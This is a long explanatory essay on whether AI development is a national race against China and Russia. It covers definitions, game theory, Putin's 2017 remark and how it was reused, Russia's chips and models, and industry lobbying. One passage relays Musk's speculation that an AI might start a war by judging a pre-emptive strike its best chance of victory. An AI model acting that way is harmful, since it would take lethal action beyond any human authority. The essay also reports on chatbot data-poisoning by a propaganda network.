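# The claim that AI development is a race against China and Russia: why AI companies make it and whether it is accurate

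## What it means to call AI development a race between nations

Many technology executives and American officials describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between nations that the United States must win because otherwise China, or in some versions Russia, will. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America must win the AI war". Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that labels and prepares data for training AI systems. Albergotti (2025) reported on the advertisement in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* and asked Wang about safety. "Safety is not the number one goal," Wang said. "Leadership is the number one goal."

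The page pointed readers to a letter, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*. In it, Wang wrote that China's government was investing at an unprecedented pace, and that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. If nothing changed, he warned, America risked "falling and staying behind". He urged Washington to spend more on AI and to shift the money from research on algorithms towards computing power and data. He also wanted it to review the regulations that affect an AI workforce, get every federal agency ready to use AI by 2027, make energy cheap, and regulate AI sector by sector, with national standards for testing the most capable models. Some of this would have brought business to Scale AI, which sold data.

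In his letter, Wang wrote of both a war and "a new kind of technological arms race". That April, in his *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025) to a House committee, he called the same thing an "emerging global race for leadership". A government will act differently depending on whether it thinks it is in a war, an arms race or a race for leadership.

### The technology and who builds it

The contest concerns AI models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late 2026 the strongest come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, followed by Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Several of them release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers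 set during training) anyone can download and run.

All of these companies need compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how, for at least a decade, developers steadily improved performance by using more and more data and compute. Running the models has become expensive too. Albergotti explained that newer techniques run a model several times on one problem to get a better answer, and each run uses processing power.

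Controlling chips is the easiest way for one country to limit another's AI. Unlike algorithms, which can be emailed, chips have to pass customs, and very few firms can make the best ones. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, finds near-monopolies at every layer of the supply chain. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. However, James Lewis, in CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, argues that neither side can deny AI to the other, because a competitor can combine weaker chips or use software to make up for the shortage.

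Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, though researchers' definitions vary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require it to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field, while Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, require only that it match humans on most tasks. Many specialists now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived, which makes it hard to use as the finish line of a race.

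Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. But an executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the US federal government's preferred term for AI of any kind (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. A federal document on Super Intelligence may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot on a benefits website.

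### Competition, races, arms races and zero-sum contests

Competition is the broadest of these ideas. Two or more parties want the same thing, and each tries to get more of it than the others. Competition need not end. Two airlines that share a route, for example, compete for passengers each day. If one cuts its fares, it may take customers from the other, but it may also attract people who would have gone by train, so that more people fly the route overall. A long price war can leave both airlines poorer.

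Much of what AI companies do is ordinary business competition. They sell subscriptions and business software, and a customer who leaves one company this year may come back the next. Lewis treats the AI race as largely a business competition, in which revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success.

A race is a narrower kind of competition, in which at least two parties try to reach the same endpoint first. The race to the Moon fits this definition well. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man there and bringing him back before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had its own lunar landing programme, but its giant rocket failed at all four launches. When two Americans walked on the Moon in July 1969, television viewers could see that the race was over and the United States had won. The victory gave the United States prestige and a good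 deal of engineering knowledge, but no power over the Soviet Union, which turned to building space stations.

AI development has some features of a race. Several companies have declared AGI as their goal, and governments care about the prestige of getting there. But there is no agreed end point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because an economy can always grow further. They think AI development counts as a race only if some level of AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Without such a level, AI development looks more like competition between airlines, with larger sums of money involved.

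The word "race" also conflates what people are doing with what their situation rewards. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions competing hard at chess at an event that gives all its prizes for checkers. They are playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake because the event is not a chess tournament. In the same way, companies and governments may be hurrying to build AI although hurrying does not serve even their own interests. There is plenty of evidence that they are hurrying, but it does not show whether they benefit from doing so.

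In an arms race, states build up weapons in response to each other. The standard example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that outclassed existing ones, and Germany began building its own. In 1909, alarm at the German programme led Britain to order eight more in a single year. Each navy could count the other's ships and use that count to decide how many to build.

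Political scientists have tried to define when a military build-up counts as an arms race. Michael Wallace proposed in 1979 that military spending must grow abnormally fast in two or more rival states at once, because of their rivalry. Normal growth was 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. The defence analyst Paul Scharre applied this test to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and found that AI fails it. One estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent. Private companies spend far more on AI, but mostly not on weapons.

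Scharre's verdict is sound for military spending as a whole but less secure for spending on AI. The Pentagon's requests for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is growth of about 31 per cent a year before inflation, though AI spending is hard to measure, and the estimate for 2020 is six times the request for 2021. Armies are also using AI. Späth describes an American system that helped planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. Scharre prefers to speak of a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. A security dilemma requires neither a finishing line nor a rapidly growing budget, and it is a better description than "race" of what the American and Chinese armed forces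 are doing.

His other objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon. No country won a race to electrify. Factories, homes and armies in many countries adopted electric power over several decades, and one country's use of it did not prevent another's. Diffusion, the spread of the technology through an economy, mattered much more than the date of the first power station. AI resembles electricity in its range of uses and in the work needed to fit it into hospitals, offices and supply depots that were not designed for it.

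Even if AI development has no finishing line, a country may still be harmed by moving slowly. Scharre gives figures for the industrial revolution, which had no finishing line either. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7 per cent in Russia, which industrialised late. Europe's share of world manufacturing went from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent in 1900, while China's fell from roughly a third to 6 per cent. Part of that shift is arithmetic, because a country's share can fall while its output grows if output elsewhere grows faster. But there were also military consequences, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. So someone who rejects the word "race" may still think that a great deal depends on who adopts AI quickly and well.

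A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain is the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum, and so is a dispute over a single province. Most rivalries are only partly zero-sum. Britain and Germany could not both have the stronger fleet, but they could have kept the same balance between their fleets for half the money. Only one country could be first on the Moon, but the rocks its astronauts brought back were useful to geologists everywhere. In AI, rank and market share are zero-sum by definition, but a medicine found with an American model can also cure a patient in Wuhan.

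Even the argument for racing, properly laid out, does not describe a zero-sum contest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it as a table of payoffs for two countries, in which higher numbers are better:

| | The rival does not race | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The home country does not race** | 3 for each | 0 for home, 4 for the rival |
| **The home country races** | 4 for home, 0 for the rival | 2 for each |

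The home country does better by racing whatever the rival does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their size. The game is not zero-sum, because mutual restraint is better for both countries than a race, and in a zero-sum game no outcome can be better than another for both players.

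### The claim in five premises

The race claim, when its proponents make it in full, has five premises, the last of which is also its practical upshot:

1. The rival is trying to reach the same goal.
2. The two are close enough for speed to decide the outcome.
3. Whoever arrives first gains lasting dominance.
4. The parties are nations with opposed interests.
5. So the home country must speed up, regulate lightly and hold the rival back.

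Nearly all of this is in Wang's letter. He wrote that China is investing in the same technology and has closed a gap of more than a year, that the United States might fall behind and stay behind, and that China is an adversary. His policy proposals were milder than those of many who came after him. None of the five steps he proposed would have slowed China down, and in one he asked for safety tests.

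Other people state one premise and leave the rest implied. President Trump stated the premise of lasting dominance in his September 2026 slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as did Vladimir Putin when he said in 2017 that the leader in AI will rule the world. Senator Ted Cruz went straight to policy in 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes Cruz, calls this reasoning the Regulation Sacrifice, the view that a state should drop any rules that might slow its own companies because the prize goes to whoever reaches the frontier first.

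The fifth premise, about what a government should do, depends on the first four, which describe the world. If China is not trying to build AGI, the United States can take its time over AGI without being overtaken. If one country is years ahead, a six-month delay for testing would use up little of its lead. If coming second only means smaller profits, the dangers of haste matter more by comparison. And if the parties that matter are companies, a policy aimed at Beijing does not address the rivalry between firms in San Francisco. *AI and Global Security* (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races happening at once, one among perhaps five companies and the other between the two superpowers.

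Many people who accept the premises about closeness and dominance also expect AGI soon, and expect it to speed up AI research, so that each generation of models helps to build a better one. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. If it happens, a lead of a few months at the right moment could grow until no rival can catch up, but the same lead may matter little if progress stays gradual.

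A person can accept some of the premises and reject others, and most people who have thought about it do. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the United States and China are rivals and will remain so, but they deny that China's government is racing to AGI. In their view, American companies are racing each other. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, places China behind the United States "but not by years". Because the gap is small, he doubts that reaching superintelligence first would bring dominance. If American laboratories reach it, he expects Chinese ones to follow soon after, much as the United States could not keep a monopoly on the atomic bomb.

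Sam Roggeveen, who quotes him there, writes that it mattered enormously who had the atomic bomb first in the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War. The order in which rivals get a technology may therefore matter more if they are already at war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede the most to the case for racing. They grant, for the sake of argument, that AGI is feasible soon, that it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets it and that others are racing. They still reject racing because, they argue, it raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well. If they are right, even someone who accepts all four premises needs a further argument to justify racing.

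The five premises rest on an unstated assumption that the country that builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. Rendall and colleagues object that it might not be able to, in which case nobody wins. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has come to worry about this himself. In November 2026 he wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, and he urged the industry to leave its "default path" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

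### Two meanings of winning

In much of the American debate, winning means building AGI first. This sense is closest to the race to the Moon, with the large difference that the winner is supposed to gain power over the loser. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds what he calls powerful AI before the democracies do, and he has called for tighter export controls to prevent this.

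When the second Trump administration has spoken of an AI race, it has often meant a contest for customers. One of its AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, the White House AI czar in 2025, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack includes everything from chips to finished applications. Transformer, which collects these statements, describes this as victory by diffusion. Such a race has no finishing line, and a country that is losing can win back customers later, though habits and technical standards may make that slow.

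Some governments may want a mixture of military and economic victory. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) places a third aim between these two, which is to win spheres of influence. A great power with this aim sells AI to other countries on conditions that tie them to it and shut out its rival. The Biden administration's rules on who could buy advanced chips roughly followed that pattern. When the commentary appeared in July 2025, neither Washington nor Beijing had settled on one of the three aims.

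Amodei and Sacks both want the United States to win the AI race, but their different aims lead to opposite policies on selling advanced chips to China. If the aim is to reach AGI first, every advanced chip that a Chinese company buys shortens the American lead, so the government should block the sale. If the aim is for the world to run on American technology, the same sale keeps a customer, and blocking it gives China a reason to build its own chips. Sacks makes this second argument, which suits Nvidia, the leading seller of such chips. Nvidia has called the export controls "misguided".

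## Putin's remark and Russia's place in the contest

Vladimir Putin made his remark about AI on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, at a televised "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region. The Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch. Its English transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), contains only his opening remarks, which do not mention AI. In them he urged the pupils to choose a profession early. He told them that other countries had more people and better technology, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He specified that he meant competitors and not "enemies of every stripe".

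Putin made his famous remark about AI in the conversation with pupils, and its English wording comes from news reports. According to EWDN's *Putin to Russian students*, he called AI the future "not only for Russia, but for all humankind" and said it brought colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. He then said that whoever leads in this field will become "the ruler of the world".

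Putin added that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", as AP's *Putin* (2017) translates it. GantNews has him wanting to keep a monopoly out of any particular "pair of hands". He promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it already shared nuclear technology. According to AAP's *Putin* (2017), he also predicted that drones will fight future wars, and that a side whose drones have been destroyed "will have no other choice but to surrender".

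People have read the remark as a threat, as a warning and as encouragement to pupils. The full passage reads much more naturally as a warning about what would happen if somebody else took the lead in AI than as a threat. Putin added that nobody should have a monopoly, which he would be unlikely to say if he were announcing a bid for world rule. He was also telling an audience of teenagers that the field was worth entering. Those who read the remark as a threat can point to the drones and to Russian military plans of the time. Gregory Allen, an American analyst of AI and security, wrote in 2017 that Russia aimed to draw 30 per cent of its combat power from remote-controlled and autonomous machines by 2030.

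The promise to share is less generous than it sounds, because Russia shares nuclear technology mostly by selling it. At Akkuyu in Turkey, the state company Rosatom is building a power station that it will also own and run, which ties Turkey to Russia for decades. If Putin had the same arrangement in mind for AI, he was offering customers access on Russian terms. That would give Russia influence over them, though far less than ruling the world.

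### How Musk, Altman and Karp used the remark

Coverage of the remark soon dropped its qualifications. On 4 September, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reported in Fortune that Putin had declared control of AI to be crucial to global power. The same day Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI two years earlier, responded on Twitter: "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo." He added that an AI system might start the war itself, if it calculated that a pre-emptive strike offered the best chance of victory. Musk, one of the first well-known technologists to take up the remark, used it to argue that the competition was dangerous, not that America had to win.

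Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in The Washington Post in July 2024 that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake the United States. As evidence, he wrote that Putin had "darkly warned" that the country that wins the AI race will become the ruler of the world, and in the same sentence he cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Altman added both the country and the race to Putin's remark, which referred only to "whoever" becomes the leader and could apply equally to a company. He also left out Putin's opposition to a monopoly and his offer to share the technology.

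Pairing Putin's remark with China's goal also makes Russia look stronger than it is, because readers may assume that Russia, like China, had a government plan with targets and dates. Russia had no national AI strategy until October 2019, more than two years after Putin's remark to pupils, when he signed the decree translated as the Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019).

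Alex Karp names Russia for a different reason, which is that it fights wars. He runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to Western armed forces, including Ukraine's. In August 2024 he told Maureen Dowd of The New York Times that the United States would very likely end up in a war on three fronts, with China, Russia and Iran, and therefore had to press on with autonomous weapons. His argument would hold even if no Russian company could build a frontier model, whereas Altman's would lose half its evidence.

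The remark shows that in 2017 a head of state was willing to say in public that leadership in AI would bring supreme power. He probably believed it, since he said much the same in 2019. This has some importance, because a ruler who thinks the prize is that large may take risks to win it or to stop someone else from winning it. But Putin is not an AI researcher and he gave the pupils no argument, so the quotation is not evidence that AI will let anyone rule the world. It also provides no evidence about the quality of Russian AI. In July 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) still presented it as an outlook on "geopolitical dominance".

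### What Putin has said since

In May 2019 Putin said that whoever secured a monopoly in AI would rule the world. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, he complained more specifically that Western models ignored or distorted Russian culture, and called their dominance in Russia dangerous and unacceptable. In December 2024 he said that Russia must take part "on equal terms" in the global race to create strong AI, a term close in meaning to AGI. This statement fits the American picture of the contest better than any of his others. A year later he again warned against depending on foreign systems.

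On 26 November 2026, Putin took back his claim that a country that led in AI would be master of the world. He was speaking in Moscow at AI Journey, an annual conference held by Sber, Russia's largest bank. The newswire ПРАЙМ reported in *Путин рассказал, что необходимо для технологического превосходства* (2026) that he recalled making the claim ten years earlier and said the situation had changed radically. He said that having even the newest generation of AI "no longer guarantees either technological superiority or sustainable long-term development". To lead, he said, a country had to get people and autonomous systems working together, and rebuild its management, industry and social services around that task.

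This argument for diffusion suits a country that has no frontier model. Putin may have come to believe it after watching several companies and countries reach similar abilities within months of each other, or he may have been playing down the importance of a race that Russia was not going to win.

Some coverage reversed the meaning of the speech. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026), posted four minutes before ПРАЙМ's report, reported that Putin had warned that the leading countries in AI would become masters of the world, and that he had been saying so for ten years. In fact, he had repeated the old line to withdraw it. Because of such coverage, people could cite Putin's 2026 speech in support of the view he gave up in it.

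The rest of the speech was mostly about independence. Anadolu Ajansı's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı* quotes him as saying that Russia must not again be in a position where someone presses a button and everything stops working. He argued that models trained on foreign values shape the thinking of millions of people without their noticing. He asked the government for measures to speed up the use of Russian models, proposed updating the national strategy to run to 2036, and wanted every mobile operating system to let users choose a Russian model. He still spoke of a technology race between countries, and said that shortages of electricity and grid capacity were making it harder.

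His other statements that autumn are not entirely consistent. On 1 October he called the "digital totalitarianism" that AI might bring anti-human and a dead end, according to Москва 24's *Путин назвал "цифровой тоталитаризм" при развитии ИИ антигуманным, мрачным и тупиковым* (2026). On 19 November he met Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and told reporters that the three had discussed threats from AI, according to Парламентская газета's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026). At the press conference afterwards he claimed that Russia had a "global advantage" in AI. RT's one-sentence report, *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026), gives no grounds for this claim, which fits poorly with a speech a week later about avoiding dependence on foreigners. On 1 December he told an investment forum that keeping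 AI technology within a single corporation was practically impossible, according to Life.ru's *Путин* (2026).

Putin has consistently opposed anyone else's monopoly on AI. In 2017 he feared that one would emerge and make its owner ruler of the world. By December 2026 he thought that no corporation could keep the technology to itself, and that having the best model would not be enough on its own.

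### Russian models, chips and specialists

Unlike most countries, Russia has AI companies that can train large models. Sber, which is majority state-owned, makes a family of models called GigaChat. In November 2025 it released the weights of a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, a 702-billion-parameter model that its engineers trained from scratch. The design closely follows that of V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released eleven months earlier. Parameter count is a poor measure of ability, but training a model this large is still an achievement. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, told Reuters in 2025 that countries with their own large language models were forming a new "nuclear club", and he counted Russia as a member.

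Yandex, Russia's main search company, has relied on Chinese work more directly. It built YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, by further training Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. T-Bank built its T-Pro models the same way. This is a sensible way to save money, and the resulting models can be very good at Russian. Nobody abroad can switch off a model once a company has downloaded its weights, which addresses part of Putin's worry about the button. But this approach does not put Russia in a position to overtake anyone, because each new generation depends on what Chinese developers choose to publish.

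The shortage of chips is probably the largest obstacle. The United States restricted technology exports to Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Nvidia stopped its shipments the following month. The fastest Russian supercomputer in the 2025 Top500 list, Yandex's Chervonenkis, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, a type introduced in 2020. In 2024, Musk's company xAI filled its first data centre in Memphis with 100,000 chips from the next generation, which is considerably faster. That is more than 60 times as many chips, and American companies have built much larger sites since.

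Public lists miss some of what Russia has, because its companies have reason to hide how they get around sanctions. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical firm had sent Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, between April and August of that year. A server of this type holds eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained nearly 9,000. Sanctions have not cut Russia off from advanced servers, but this was one of the largest known deliveries, and it would have held less than a tenth as many chips as the Memphis site.

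Russia is also short of money. Its central bank held its main interest rate at 21 per cent from October 2024 to June 2025, which made it hard to borrow for a data centre that may never pay for itself. In November 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı, Putin said that AI needs huge investments whose commercial success nobody can guarantee, and that banks financing the projects should take this into account. He also proposed building large and small nuclear power stations and modernising the grid, which will take years.

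Russia has also lost skilled workers to emigration. In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 information-technology specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had gone abroad that year and not come back. He added that most of them were still working for Russian companies, so those companies lost fewer than 100,000 workers. Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business in 2024 and became Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. It kept a group of engineers who had emigrated, including some who had built Russia's best computing infrastructure. In September 2025 Nebius signed a contract worth at least $17.4 billion to supply Microsoft, one of the American companies that Russia would have to catch.

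International rankings also place Russia well behind the United States and China. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index for 2024 put it 31st of 83 countries, below India and Brazil. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe, all of them French. Such rankings favor openness and publication in English, so they may underrate a country under sanctions, but even a generous correction would not raise Russia to second place.

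### What Russia can do without a frontier model

Russia can build dangerous AI weapons despite its weak position at the frontier. When jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot, a small model on a cheap chip can recognise a vehicle or a stretch of road and steer the drone towards it. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that finds and selects targets on its own. Its computer was a Chinese-made board carrying an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module sold openly for robots and cameras. Russia also has years of daily experience of drone warfare against a capable opponent, which may be more useful to an army than a better chatbot.

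In cyberattacks, it matters little who built the model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team found malicious software, now known as LameHug, in emails to government officials. It attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. The software sent requests to Qwen, a Chinese model, through the American platform Hugging Face, and the model returned commands for collecting files from the victim's computer. If the attribution is right, Russian spies carried out the attack without needing GigaChat. Russia is exposed to the same kind of attack. Putin said at AI Journey that specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks, as РБК reported in *Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании ИИ* (2026).

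The evidence on propaganda is more mixed. In March 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that a pro-Kremlin network of websites called Pravda had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently so that chatbots would absorb them. When NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false stories from the network, they repeated them a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that August, found a rate of only 5 per cent, and found that chatbots cited the network mainly on obscure subjects where little else had been written. The rates probably differ because NewsGuard asked specifically about claims that the network was spreading. Flooding the internet with articles seems to work much better on obscure subjects than on those that reliable outlets cover.

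### Which premises hold for Russia

Of the race claim's five premises, the one about opposed interests fits Russia best. Russia is at war with a country that the United States has armed, its largest AI developer is mostly state-owned, and its armed forces use AI every day. But Russian and American interests are not completely opposed if Putin, Trump and Xi really did discuss the dangers of AI in Shenzhen. The National's *Trump, Putin and Xi hold unprecedented trilateral meeting in China* (2026) calls them the leaders of the world's three biggest nuclear powers, and Russia's nuclear weapons explain its presence at the meeting better than its AI model GigaChat does.

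Judging by Putin's speeches, Russia may no longer be pursuing the same goal. In 2024 he wanted Russia to have an equal part in the race for strong AI. In 2026 he asked mainly for Russian models on Russian phones and for machines to ease a shortage of workers. These aims are much closer to what Russia can afford.

Russia is not close behind the United States in AI. It is short of chips, capital and specialists, and its companies build partly on Chinese models that themselves trail the American ones. A six-month delay in the United States would not let Russia take the lead. Russia could conceivably jump ahead by stealing the weights of an American model, since its intelligence services are good at breaking into computers. But that is a reason for American companies to guard their models better. Building a stronger model sooner would only give Russia something more valuable to steal.

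Whether the first to develop advanced AI would gain lasting dominance depends on the technology, and Russia's weakness does not settle it. But Putin's limited authority on the subject is no longer a reason to believe that the winner would dominate.

Ukraine needs jammers, interceptors and better drones of its own, and ministries need secure software. AI can help with all of these, so there is a case for moving quickly on defence. But Russia is not a reason to hurry towards AGI or to spare frontier developers from regulation. When a chief executive cites both Russia and China as reasons to do either, the argument depends entirely on China.

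## How AI companies came to speak of a race, and why

In July 2017, six weeks before Putin spoke to the schoolchildren, China's State Council published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Soon afterwards, the think tank CSIS and Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that earns nearly all its money from the US government, compared the coming contest with the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic and suggested that it might matter more. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to China to that year, and has collected many of the statements companies have made since.

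### The early pitches

Sam Altman used a more alarming version in private. According to The New Yorker, he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just "a sales pitch", the magazine reported. No public evidence of such a project has appeared since. OpenAI was then a small non-profit laboratory with no sales to protect, but it stood to gain the funding Altman was asking for.

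Mark Zuckerberg cited Chinese competition as a reason to leave Facebook alone when senators questioned him in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors that worked under different rules. An Associated Press photographer photographed his notes, which included a prepared reply to proposals to break up Facebook, saying that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier, when Facebook still hoped to return to the Chinese market, he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, records that his deputy Sheryl Sandberg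 also cited Chinese competition in 2019 to deflect scrutiny of American firms.

Defence suppliers wanted bigger military budgets. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI. Alex Karp of Palantir has said that either America will own AI or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Outsiders can hardly check that comparison because so much of the spending is secret. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts under which the government may spend up to $10 billion. The military already used Palantir's software widely, so the company might have won much of this work without mentioning China.

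The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave these arguments official standing. Congress created it in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission wrote that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans" and asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal money for research and closer ties with commercial suppliers. Companies like those of its members stood to gain from these measures. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and funds he had backed invested in dozens of AI companies while he was chairman. But the commission also asked for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, which did little for companies that sell cloud services, so that request is easier to explain by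 a real concern about security.

### What OpenAI asked the White House for

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited proposals for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) submitted its proposals on 13 March and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The submission refers to China, its government or its ruling party 29 times by the ninth page, and brings China into each of OpenAI's five requests.

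| What OpenAI asked for | How China came into it | What OpenAI stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Federal protection from state AI laws | State rules burden American companies and are harder to enforce on Chinese ones | Voluntary dealings with one federal office, and protection from liability |
| Export rules that spread American AI | China and its allies would have no access, and friendly countries would ban Huawei's chips | A larger foreign market, with fewer limits on computing power |
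| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the works whatever foreign law says | Cheaper training data and a stronger defence in court |
| Help with infrastructure | China can command energy, data and money | Power and sites for data centres |
| Faster adoption of AI by the government | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and armed forces | The government as a customer |

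China matters much more to some of these requests than to others. Any policy on exporting AI has to deal with China. On copyright, OpenAI reasoned that Chinese developers probably have the same data already, so a strict rule would handicap American laboratories and do little for authors. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but Congress could let companies train on books and require them to pay for it, in which case OpenAI would spend more but keep access to the data. On state laws, OpenAI cited the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. Most bills never become law, and OpenAI did not estimate how much the rest would slow American companies.

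Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had moved far from its earlier calls for regulation. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that at the 2025 hearing the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of winning against China.

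Meyer (2025) compared the proposals of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google and found that they differed widely on regulation and on how best to thwart China. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chips and for government testing of powerful models. Google, which sells cloud services, complained that existing export rules put too heavy a burden on American cloud providers.

### Advertisements and elections

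In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements on Facebook and television warning that the United States was in an AI race with China and had to "protect America's competitive edge". Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and let China pull ahead. OpenAI had already listed relief from such state laws as its first request.

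In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already written that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the super PAC's practical aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

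Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives the main spending figures from Sledge's (2026) article for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI bill and who lost in June. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and still held $34 million.

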